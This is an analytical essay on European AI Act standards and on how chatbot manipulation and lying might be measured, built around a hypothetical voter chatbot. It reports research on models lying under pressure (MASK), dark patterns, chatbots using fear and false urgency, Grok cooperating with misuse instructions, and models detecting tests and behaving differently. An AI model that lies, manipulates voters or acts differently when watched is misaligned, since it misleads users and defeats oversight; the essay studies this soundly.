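JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting existing international standards. ISO 31000, the best-known general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives are those of the organisation using the standard. A risk in this sense can be welcome. The organisation may keep it, insure against it or even increase it to pursue an opportunity. ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on managing AI risk, builds on ISO 31000.

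For a company that sells a voter chatbot, the main risk to its objectives might be that a newspaper exposes the chatbot's tactics. The company could reduce that risk by making the tactics harder to notice, or it could insure itself against claims for damages, but neither would help voters.

The AI Act addresses risks of harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that managing these risks is fundamentally different from protecting an organisation's objectives, the usual aim of existing international AI standards. The Centre adds that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. ISO 31000 consists of guidelines, so it does not qualify. The Centre recommends product safety standards as a model, with additions for software and fundamental rights.

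The Joint Research Centre also expects providers to demonstrate that their precautions work, using tests with suitable metrics and thresholds. The standard should set clear requirements for "the processes and outcomes to be achieved", but it need not prescribe precautions for every system. For a voter chatbot, the relevant outcome would be how much manipulation remains after the provider has taken its precautions.

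### The draft on risk management

JTC 21's draft European standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), follows the product safety model. It excludes risks faced by organisations and, like the AI Act, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. An annex deals separately with ISO 31000.

The draft follows much the same steps as ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, from a management policy on acceptable risk to a judgement of the remaining risk. It adds a chapter on testing, including tests in real-world conditions. It also includes a "risk scenario" among the steps that lead from a hazard to harm.

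Like ISO 14971, the draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, described an earlier version in February. That version set out methods for determining whether a provider's measures could achieve an acceptable level of risk, and its description explicitly mentioned vulnerable people. JTC 21 was revising the scope at the time, and the scope published in May mentions neither the methods nor vulnerable people. The committee has not necessarily removed the methods, since the May draft still has chapters on evaluating residual risk, but the scope now makes clear that the provider sets the acceptable level.

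The Commission asked for standards that contain objectively verifiable criteria, but JTC 21's draft standard, prEN 18228, requires each provider to set its own objective criteria. The Commission will have to decide whether this is enough when it assesses the final text. It accepted a similar arrangement for medical devices, where Annex ZA limits the presumption of conformity to the manufacturer's procedure. The same limit in prEN 18228 would let the Commission cite the standard without endorsing any provider's view of how much manipulation is acceptable.

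CEN-CENELEC define objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something", obtained by observation, measurement, testing or other means. A survey of voters or a competitor's test results might qualify. An annex discusses objective evidence in relation to the criteria. The draft defines verification as confirming through objective evidence that a product or activity fulfils specified requirements, and reviewing documents can be enough. If the requirement is a limit that the provider chose, verification confirms only that the provider stayed within it.

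Another annex, on fundamental rights, has sections on how the protection of rights varies and on establishing acceptability criteria for "interferences" with them. In law, an interference is any restriction of a right, justified or not. Under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the law may restrict most rights if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact, but human dignity is inviolable. A provider may therefore conclude that a small remaining risk of manipulation is tolerable if it regards manipulation as an interference with the freedom to form an opinion, but that no deliberate manipulation is tolerable if it regards manipulation as an attack on dignity.

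The fundamental rights annex is informative, meaning it sets no requirements. A provider could disregard its guidance and still follow the standard. The Commission excluded the guidance sections of the radio equipment standards from the presumption of conformity for the same reason.

CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' online catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*. SFS (2026), the Finnish standards body, took comments until 9 July, while the German consultation, announced in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), ran from 11 September to 11 November. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the result of the enquiry by early December.

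The catalogue lists 30 March 2027 as the forecast publication date, a month after the Commission's request expires, so the Commission may have to extend it. If CEN and CENELEC meet that date, the Commission will have eight months to assess and cite the standard before the high-risk requirements apply to voter chatbots.

### A voter chatbot under the draft

Suppose a company follows prEN 18228 when building a chatbot that a political party will use to win over undecided voters.

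The company first records the chatbot's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse, which the draft defines to include intentional misuse. For example, a campaign might instruct the chatbot to discourage the other party's supporters from voting. The company also lists characteristics of the chatbot that could create risks, such as its ability to remember what a voter said in an earlier conversation.

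It uses these to work out how harm could occur. The hazard might be the chatbot's ability to adapt its arguments to a person's fears. In one risk scenario, a voter mentions a recent burglary, and the chatbot has learned in training that frightening stories keep people talking. The hazardous situation arises when the chatbot tells this anxious voter that burglaries will double unless they pledge their support that evening. The harm is a decision the voter would not have made if they had been able to think it over.

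An assessor can compare this analysis with the draft's examples of hazards and with known problems in similar chatbots, and ask about anything missing. But the company might describe the same behaviour as "responding to voters' concerns" and record no hazard. The assessor would then have to argue that the behaviour is manipulation rather than persuasion.

Next, the company needs criteria for acceptable risk. In a hypothetical case, companies A and B are about to sell identical chatbots. Each runs 10,000 conversations with simulated voters and has three people read every conversation for improper pressure. The readers at both companies reach the same judgements, but the companies have chosen different criteria.

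| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as improper pressure | At least two of the three readers find it | At least one of the three readers finds it |
| Highest acceptable rate | 0.5 per cent of conversations | 1 per cent of conversations |
| Evidence for that rate | The rate found in calls by human canvassers | Consultation with voters' organisations |
| Test result | 30 conversations, or 0.3 per cent | 150 conversations, or 1.5 per cent |
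| Conclusion | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

Company B's limit is twice as high, but its chatbot fails because B counts more conversations as manipulative. Both sets of criteria are objective in the sense that anyone who applied them to the readers' judgements would reach the same conclusion. The draft specifies no acceptable level, so both companies could follow it as long as both sets of criteria met its general requirements for such criteria. Under internal control, each company would decide for itself whether its criteria met those requirements.

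The companies must also estimate how much harm the pressure does. If 400,000 people each have one conversation with the chatbot, a rate of 0.3 per cent means about 1,200 of them will come under improper pressure. The chatbot changes 120 votes if one in ten of those people votes differently as a result, and 12 if one in a hundred does. A simulated voter has no real vote to change, so company A has to guess this proportion or test the chatbot on people.

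The draft provides for testing in real-world conditions, for which participants may have to give informed consent. People who agree to test a persuasive chatbot may be warier than people who come across it on a political party's website, in which case the company would underestimate its effect. An assessor could check that the company wrote its test plan before seeing the results, and could give a sample of the conversations to new readers. If they found pressure three times as often as the company reported, the assessor would have good reason to doubt the company's figure.

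Both companies must then control the risk, starting with the design. They could stop the chatbot from storing what voters say about their fears, add a filter that blocks threats and false deadlines, and warn campaigns against instructions that encourage pressure. Company A cannot skip these steps just because its chatbot already meets its limit, since Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible.

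The difference between the two companies matters most when no feasible measure would lower the rates further. Company A may then judge the residual risk acceptable and sell its chatbot, while company B must change its chatbot's purpose or abandon the chatbot. Because the standard sets no level, an authority that objected to A's decision would have to show that A's criteria were inadequate under the AI Act itself.

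Finally, each company must judge all the remaining risks together, including false claims, one-sided selections of true facts and wrong information about how to vote. The draft also provides a process for setting criteria for this overall risk. Company A might accept the total if each risk is within its own limit, while Company B might reject it if the same first-time voters are exposed to several of the risks. An assessor can read each company's reasons, but the draft has no scale for combining different risks, such as those from a misleading fact and a frightening story.

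### The first cited standard

EN 18286:2026, the quality management standard, covers the provider's organisation. According to the October 2025 draft, partly reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence - Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), quality here can be understood as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. The draft covers tasks such as identifying those requirements, assigning responsibilities, controlling changes to the system, monitoring it after sale and reporting serious incidents. An informative annex describes how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights.

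The draft failed its public enquiry, which closed at the end of January 2026. It fell short on both the number of national bodies in favour and the population-weighted vote. The committee received 1,288 comments, more than 20 per page. ETUC reported that the committee had scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to discuss disputed responses. The national bodies voted on a revised text in June. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article published by the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

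Much of this standard should be easy to check. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says the standard turns legal requirements into practical processes "which can be verified" and will give consumers stronger safeguards against misleading AI. An assessor could confirm, for example, that a chatbot company has someone responsible for voters' complaints, investigates them and records the outcome. Such a company might discover manipulation sooner than a disorganised one, but its chatbot could still be manipulative.

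According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, the main provision that EN 18286 supports is Article 17, on quality management. Other standards deal with risk management under Article 9 and accuracy and robustness under Article 15, and the Commission's rules don't allow EN 18286 to cover those requirements by reference. A chatbot company that follows EN 18286 therefore gains no presumption that it has reduced the risk of manipulation far enough.

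Even the presumption for Article 17 is open to question, because the Commission, in its request, describes the presumption under Article 40 of the AI Act as applying to Articles 9 to 15. Read literally, this means that following EN 18286 would be strong evidence that a provider complies with Article 17, but an authority would not be legally bound to presume it.

CEN and CENELEC put ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, to enquiry for adoption in Europe, but ETUC notes that they do not intend to harmonise it under the AI Act. A certificate for that standard would therefore not give a company the presumption of conformity.

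### The other drafts

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, counted 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development as of July 2026. Many of these, including a published standard on the competence of AI ethicists, fall outside the ten subjects on which the Commission requested standards.

| Subject | Document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, now in three parts | Part 1 issued for comment in 2026; all three parts in development in July |
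| Accuracy and robustness | Part 2 of prEN 18229 until the parts changed | Working group's final text due to go to the Commission in February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In public enquiry from 7 May 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026, before enquiry |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026, before enquiry |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 |

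Some of these standards could indirectly help an assessor of a voter chatbot. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) has a section on deciding which events a system should log, and the logs may later show what the chatbot told voters. CEN's *Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) is relevant if an outsider could break into the chatbot and change its messages.

According to ETUC, the draft standard on bias covers only bias that the provider and deployer did not intend, which limits its use against manipulation. If a campaign's chatbot put more pressure on elderly voters because of its training data, the provider could use the standard to find and correct the problem, but the standard would not apply if the campaign had asked for that pressure.

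A separate draft, prEN ISO/IEC 23282, sets out numerical and non-numerical methods for evaluating how well language-processing systems perform their function. A provider might use these methods to find out how often a chatbot misstates a party's tax policy, but not how much pressure the chatbot puts on voters.

CEN and CENELEC have changed their procedures to finish the work sooner. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that on 30 September 2025 their Technical Board postponed new AI projects not directly linked to the Commission's request until the requested standards reach public enquiry. In October, the Board allowed JTC 21 to publish requested standards after a successful enquiry without the usual formal vote.

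This shortcut was not available for EN 18286 because the draft failed its enquiry, so the national bodies could judge the text again after the committee had dealt with their comments. If prEN 18228 passes its enquiry, they may not get that second chance. In that case, a national body that voted for the draft but asked for stricter rules on acceptability criteria could not formally vote against a final text that ignored its request. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, writes in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that such changes to working methods have caused heated debate among the experts, who want to meet the deadlines but also to produce technically sound standards.

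### A nudging standard without a legal link

The text that comes closest to addressing manipulation is ISO/IEC 25029, an international draft on AI-enhanced nudging. A nudge is a feature that steers people towards a choice without forbidding the alternatives or making them much more costly. For example, a canteen can nudge customers towards fruit by putting it at eye level. An AI system can choose a different nudge for each person and learn which ones work. A voter chatbot might tell one person that their neighbours have already voted and remind another that the polling station closes in an hour.

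According to ETUC, the draft contains definitions, guidance, a methodology, requirements for designing responsible nudges, and "key indicators" for general and sector-specific use. It is meant for organisations that develop or use such nudges and for groups that protect consumers, workers and other people. In February 2026 the international committee expected to finish dealing with comments by early March and then put the draft to a ballot. The draft was still in development in July.

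A requirement on nudging could be more specific than a duty to manage risks to fundamental rights. For example, a standard could require a chatbot to make only true statements about what other voters have done, and to explain on request why it chose a message for a particular person. An assessor could test both requirements without measuring anyone's state of mind. Like a cap on false statements, these rules would miss manipulation that uses true statements.

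ISO/IEC 25029 has no apparent link to any EU law. Nudging is not one of the Commission's ten subjects, and both ETUC and Portail Qualité list the project under international work rather than among the European standards for the AI Act. Without a request from the Commission, following the standard would not give providers a presumption of conformity, even if ISO and IEC published it and CEN and CENELEC adopted it.

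The Commission could change this without introducing a new subject. Its request allows additional documents on risk management "if necessary", and CEN and CENELEC may base harmonised standards on international ones that are compatible with the AI Act. They would have to check, for instance, that the idea of a responsible nudge in the draft of ISO/IEC 25029 does not permit a technique that Article 5 prohibits. Unless a harmonised standard is based on ISO/IEC 25029, a chatbot provider that complies with it once it is available could present that compliance only as evidence of precautions against manipulation.

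## Whether manipulation and deception can be measured well enough

Researchers can count the lies a chatbot tells, the pressure tactics it uses and the people who change their minds after talking to it. None of these counts measures manipulation as Article 5 defines it, because the ban applies only when a technique, an impaired decision and likely significant harm occur together. Some may still be good enough to support a narrower requirement.

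To set a limit on manipulation, a standard would need a test that meets four conditions. The test must measure what the law means by manipulation. Two laboratories that test the same voter chatbot must get roughly the same result. Worse scores must correspond to more harm. The result must also hold for real voters, who may behave differently from the people or programs in the test. The gauge for the gaps between cot bars meets the equivalent of all four conditions, since a gap that is too wide in the laboratory is just as dangerous at home.

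### Manipulative features in replies

A dark pattern is a design feature that steers users against their own intentions, such as a cancel button that is hard to find. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested 14 language models for six kinds:

- promoting the developer's own products
- posing as a friend to keep users coming back
- flattering users' opinions
- pretending to be human
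- producing harmful content
- "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it.

The 660 prompts, some written by hand and the rest generated with language models, were designed to provoke each behaviour. Three models then judged every reply. On average, 48 per cent of conversations contained a dark pattern, and the rates for individual tested models ranged from 30 to 61 per cent. The tested models are now old, so the scores matter mainly for what they show about the method.

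DarkBench tests whether a model uses manipulative techniques, but not whether they change anyone's decisions or cause harm, because no human user takes part. Even the techniques it tests match the law only loosely. A model that writes a fake news story on request produces harmful content, but it doesn't manipulate the person who asked for it. A voter chatbot that invents a deadline fits none of the six categories. The overall score averages all six, so a developer could improve it by blocking harmful content even as its chatbot became more manipulative.

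The prompts were meant to provoke dark patterns, so the 48 per cent also does not estimate how often people encounter them. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test chatbots with the hidden instructions that companies give them. For a voter chatbot, the campaign's instructions might matter more than the underlying model. The judges also sometimes disagreed. Google's Gemini, for instance, found less bias towards Google's products in Gemini models' replies than the other two judges did.

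### Lies and mistakes

A chatbot that tells a voter the wrong polling date may be lying or mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by comparing what a model states under pressure with what it states without it.

To test whether a model lies, researchers first give it a reason to state something false, such as a request to draft a press statement for an organisation that would benefit from a wrong figure. They then ask the model about the same fact, for example the US poverty rate in 2020, three times in a neutral way, and add two indirect questions if the question is yes-or-no. If the answers to the neutral questions are consistent, they treat them as the model's belief. A second model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. A claim that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, while one that repeats a false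 belief counts as a mistake. An evasive answer does not count as a lie.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 such examples, and none was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of them. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to lie more. A test of factual accuracy would therefore have been a poor guide to honesty, though developers have often presented such tests as measures of it.

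MASK measures one element of a deceptive technique, the presentation of false information, more precisely than DarkBench does. By design, MASK excludes lies of omission and matters of opinion, which make up much of what a campaign would want a chatbot to say. It also doesn't test whether anyone believed the lie or acted on it.

In some of the MASK examples, a model that complies helps its user deceive other people. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK, which include requests to generate disinformation or to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. Complying with such requests matters if the user is a political campaign, but it is a different failing from lying to a voter who is using the model.

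Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand to check the automated labels. The two sets agreed in 86.4 per cent of cases. That may be good enough to distinguish a model that lies in 27 per cent of examples from one that lies in 63 per cent, but not to enforce a limit of 1 per cent.

### A company's limit on lying

At least one developer has turned MASK into a numerical limit. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) required a model's dishonesty rate on MASK to be below 50 per cent before release. A model that lied in 49 per cent of the examples would meet this limit. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 27 per cent on a modified version of the test, down from 43 per cent for Grok 4, so both models were within the limit.

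xAI suggests that Grok 4.20 may have scored better because it follows instructions more closely. The company blames the same trait for making the model easier to misuse. When instructions from the operator encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32 per cent of audit scenarios, compared with 16 per cent for Grok 4. A campaign that chose the model with the better honesty score might therefore get one that is more willing to carry out dishonest instructions.

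*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises an earlier document with the same limit. It argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the risk the limit was supposed to address. xAI soon dropped the limit, and its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect in June, no longer names MASK in its section on loss of control. Under this framework, the final decision on risk reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", much like the documented expert judgement in some European standards.

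The test has changed too. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which cover newer models, list a test called "MASK-Rectified". If a European standard set a limit on one version of a benchmark, the committee would have to choose a new limit for each revision. It would also need to keep some questions secret, as Ren and colleagues did with 500 of theirs, so that developers could not train a model on the answers.

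xAI tests for manipulation with a word game called MakeMeSay. One model has 15 turns to get another to say a codeword, without using the word or letting the other model guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of its games against a small, older model. xAI calls the test "particularly simple" and concludes from the low score that the model's persuasive abilities pose no significant risk. The game tests hidden influence, but no person makes a decision in it and nobody could be harmed. The Grok 4.20 system card compares the model with humans on several biology tests, but not on MakeMeSay.

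### Experiments on people

Researchers can test more directly whether a chatbot changes decisions by comparing people who talk to it with people who do not. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine such studies, run at Google DeepMind with Gemini 3 Pro. The studies involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investments and health supplements.

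Participants first marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with one-sided information. The others exchanged at least five messages with the chatbot, which had a hidden goal, such as turning them against a policy. In one group, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards participants marked their view again and decided, for example, whether to sign a petition or give up part of their payment for a cause. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

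The table shows the percentage of people who switched sides out of those who initially leaned the other way. I calculated the percentages from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Subject | Chatbot told to manipulate | Chatbot given only the goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investments | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

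On policy and investments, both versions of the chatbot changed significantly more minds than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly. On health, only the version told to manipulate changed more minds than the cards did.

In the policy studies, a language model also searched the chatbot's replies for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it did not. Yet hardly any more people changed sides when the chatbot had those instructions. The tactics may have had a small effect that the studies could not detect. Each group contained about 500 people who could switch sides, and detecting a real difference this small would usually take almost 3,000.

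Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the chatbot might, for example, have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Still, a standard that counted all eight tactics equally would not reliably identify the chatbots that change the most minds.

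### Persuasion without manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion much as the European Commission does, but their count of changed minds includes both. A voter who switches sides after hearing a sound argument counts the same as one who gives in to a false threat.

A chatbot can persuade people without tricking them, so its persuasiveness does not show whether it is manipulative. In experiments that Akbulut and colleagues review, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the amount of factual information affected persuasion more than personalisation or model size did. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots in the United States, Canada and Poland persuaded voters mainly with relevant facts and evidence. A cap on how many voters a chatbot may persuade would therefore penalise chatbots that inform voters well, while allowing manipulative ones that persuade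 few people.

Unlike DarkBench and MASK, the experiments measure a change in what people decide, which is a legal element. A randomly assigned comparison group shows what people would have decided, on average, without the chatbot. The experiments do not establish whether the chatbot impaired anyone's ability to decide, and they cannot show significant harm because researchers may not ethically inflict it. Linking a score to real harm will probably always require other evidence, such as complaints and investigations.

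Akbulut and colleagues' results may not apply to European voters either. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, and no study took place in the EU. The chatbot's success with investments did not predict its success with health. Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing each system in the places where people will use it and for the same purposes. They did not study long relationships with a chatbot or messages tailored to exploit vulnerable people, two of the situations that worry the European Commission most.

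Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its tests of new models for harmful manipulation on these evaluations. In September 2025, it added a "critical capability level" for models with powerful manipulative abilities to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). The *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists this level under misuse. A capability level concerns what someone could do with a model, while Article 5 concerns what a particular system does. A highly persuasive model could power a harmless tutoring program, and a mediocre one could run a chatbot that threatens voters.

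### When the detector makes mistakes

All these studies except the word game depend on language models to read the replies, because paying people to read thousands of them is slow and expensive. When manipulation is rare, the errors of even a fairly good automated judge can make a numerical limit meaningless.

Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of a voter chatbot's manipulative replies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The chatbot writes 10,000 replies, and 100 of them (1 per cent) are manipulative. The detector catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900, so the measured rate is 5.75 per cent. The table compares this with two other cases.

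| True rate of manipulation | Harmless replies wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 5.75% |
| 2% | 5% | 160 | 490 | 6.50% |
| 1% | 6% | 80 | 594 | 6.74% |

One extra percentage point of wrong flags raises the reported rate more than a doubling of manipulation does. The detector could easily produce that many more wrong flags if the campaign moved on to another subject. When voters ask about crime, for example, it might mistake accurate statistics for appeals to fear.

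If a standard allowed a reported rate of up to 6.5 per cent, a chatbot that manipulated in 2 per cent of its replies could pass, while one that manipulated in 1 per cent could fail. Providers would also have an incentive to reword harmless replies instead of reducing manipulation. In the first case, that would be the quickest way to improve the score, because 495 of the 575 flags are false alarms.

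An assessor who knows how often the detector errs can correct the result. If p is the reported rate, s the share of manipulative replies that the detector catches and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the true rate is (p − f)/(s − f). In the first case, that gives (5.75 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 1 per cent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), and statisticians have used it for imperfect medical tests since 1978. But if the detector has come to wrongly flag 6 per cent of harmless replies and the assessor still assumes 5, the formula gives 2.3 per cent for a chatbot whose true rate is 1 per cent.

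People have to label a sample of replies to find out how often the detector errs, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate. In an example with a less accurate judge, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labelled answers to narrow the result to a range of ten percentage points. A range that wide would be of little use for checking a limit of 1 per cent.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) works out how strict a pass mark must be to allow for this uncertainty. Suppose a standard limits manipulation to 1 per cent of replies and accepts a 5 per cent risk of passing a chatbot that exceeds the limit. The provider tests 10,000 replies with the same detector, after people have labelled 1,000 harmless replies and 100 manipulative ones. Under the paper's formula, the chatbot passes only if the detector flags fewer than about 4.6 per cent of its replies. But this detector flags about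 5 per cent of replies from a chatbot that never manipulates anyone, so even that chatbot would usually fail. People would have to label about 3,000 harmless replies to give it an even chance of passing.

Software can do the arithmetic. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another way to combine a few expert labels with many automated ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulates judges whose scores are systematically too high or too low, and finds that uncorrected scores lead to many more false positives in statistical tests. A standard could require corrections like these, along with a fixed version of the detector. Without them, a measured rate above a 1 per cent limit could be due to the chatbot or to errors in the detector, and nobody could tell which.

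The earlier calculation that about 3,000 test conversations without manipulation would support a limit of 1 in 1,000 assumed an assessor who makes no mistakes. If each conversation contained just one reply, this detector would flag about 150 of the 3,000 even if the chatbot had manipulated nobody.

### Whether people agree on what to count

The corrections treat human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that the people labelling the replies agree with one another, or that a set procedure settles their disagreements. The evidence that labellers agree about manipulation is weak.

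Akbulut and colleagues first tested their automated judge on clear examples labelled by university experts, and it was right 94.8 per cent of the time. On replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, many of them borderline, it agreed with human readers only 57.3 per cent of the time. For a small sample of these replies, they also measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the automated judge, and slightly below zero between the experts and ordinary readers.

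The sample contained few easy cases, so agreement would probably be higher on everyday conversations. But a chatbot designed to win votes within the rules is likely to produce many borderline replies. If one laboratory hired experts and another hired ordinary readers, they could reach different verdicts on the same chatbot. Correcting the detector would only bring each laboratory's result closer to the judgments of the people it hired.

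This is a problem of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A test can lack construct validity and still give repeatable results, as the smoking machine did. Akbulut and colleagues also found that the chatbot used more manipulative tactics with participants simulated by language models than with people, so a provider that tested only on simulated voters might misjudge its chatbot's behaviour. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which would make a score unreliable, much as defeat devices did in the diesel tests.

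More generally, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers mostly design evaluations to compare models, whereas the AI Act requires a provider to show that a system is good enough for its purpose. DarkBench, for example, can rank 14 models, but the best of them might still be unfit to talk to voters.

Measurement works better when people can agree on the right answer. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) ran a trial self-certification of a system that recognises emotions in faces, using a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. They could test the system on labelled photographs, but found that the original data could not show whether it worked equally well for people of different races and ages. They added the missing information and improved the system, which then met the catalogue's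 criteria for reliability and fairness. They did not assess the catalogue's dimension on autonomy and control, the one closest to manipulation.

### Scales, comparisons and trials

A standard could avoid some of these problems by not requiring an absolute rate of manipulation. It could instead use an ordinal scale, which ranks cases without measuring the distance between them, as doctors do when they grade burns. A scale for voter chatbots might have four grades, from mildest to worst: ordinary argument, emotional pressure based on accurate facts, misleading claims, and false threats aimed at a voter's known fears. The standard could forbid the worst grade and require the provider to investigate any case in the grade below.

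The DeepMind results give this idea some support, because the automated judge was much more reliable on clear cases than on borderline ones. People could then read the replies it flagged and dismiss the false alarms. In the first detector example, they would read 575 replies instead of 10,000, but would never see the 20 manipulative replies that the detector missed. They should not average the grades, since nobody has established how many mild cases equal a severe one.

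Assessors could also compare the chatbot with human canvassers by mixing transcripts from both and running them through the same detector. Suppose the canvassers manipulate in 1 per cent of their replies and the chatbot in 2 per cent. The measured difference would be 0.75 percentage points if the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless replies, and 0.74 if it wrongly flags 6 per cent. The change in the error rate that made the absolute limit unusable therefore has little effect on the comparison.

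This comparison works only if the detector makes the same mistakes with human and chatbot text, and a language model used as the detector might flag less manipulation in text written in its own style. The comparison would also have to count manipulative tactics rather than changed votes. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots persuaded people better than paid human persuaders did, and a chatbot that succeeded by providing more facts should not fail the test for that reason. Matching human canvassers may also be too lenient a standard for a system that can talk to hundreds of thousands of people at once.

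Tamponi and colleagues describe robustness tests that compare a system's behaviour before and after a change in its input. For a voter chatbot, assessors could run the same conversation with a calm voter and an anxious one, and require that the chatbot not put more pressure on the anxious voter. This would test for the exploitation of vulnerability without first deciding how much pressure is acceptable in general.

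Controlled trials come closest to measuring manipulation as the law defines it. A provider could randomly assign volunteers to its chatbot or to a version with the same goal and facts but no pressure tactics. If the original chatbot changed more votes, the facts could not explain the difference. The provider could then reveal the tactics and ask the volunteers whether they stood by their decisions. If many did not, that would be evidence that the chatbot had impaired their judgement.

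A standard should require the provider to show that any difference between the two versions is smaller than a set margin, as drug companies do when they compare a new medicine with an established one. If the standard required only that the versions show no statistically significant difference, a provider could pass by testing 50 people, because so small a trial would miss all but the largest effects. If a little under half of the volunteers switch sides with either version, the provider would need about 1,200 people in each group to rule out a difference of five percentage points, and about 31,000 to rule out a difference of one. If 400,000 undecided voters then used the chatbot, a difference of one percentage point would mean 4,000 votes.

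## Who answers for the value judgements in a standard

The draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, leaves the provider of a chatbot for voters to decide how much manipulation is acceptable. Critics such as Gornet and Maxwell want regulators and judges to make that decision. Their objection carries more weight if the people affected by a standard cannot read it, influence it or challenge it. Anyone can read a harmonised standard once it has legal force. Before then, outsiders can comment on a draft, but they cannot follow the committee's discussions or find out which companies its members work for. It is unsettled whether a voter could get a court to overturn a standard for being too lenient.

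### Three rulings on standards and the law

Until 2016 many people regarded standards as self-regulation that judges could not review, according to *When the technical meets the political*. That changed with a dispute over a youth centre in Dublin, which cracked when the stone under its floors swelled. The builder, James Elliott Construction, sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for such stone.

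In *James Elliott* (C-613/14), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because the standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it. The Court relied on the Commission's control over the process, although a private body writes the text. It also held that neither the standard nor the presumption that products meeting it are fit for use bound the Irish court in a private contract dispute over stone. A voter who sued a chatbot company under national law might therefore argue that the presumption of conformity does not settle her claim.

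*Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20) concerned the ISO methods for measuring tar, which EU law makes compulsory although they have never been published in the Official Journal. In February 2022 the Court upheld the law but ruled that such standards bind the general public only if they are published there. They bind manufacturers even without such publication, because manufacturers can get the text from national standards bodies.

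The 2022 ruling would be of little help to a voter, because a harmonised standard on AI is voluntary for companies and imposes no duties on voters. The standard affects voters only through the presumption of conformity.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in July 2021. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions in March 2024, because the public has an overriding interest in reading standards that form part of EU law. The judgment left copyright in standards intact, according to *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), a press release from the German electrical engineering association VDE.

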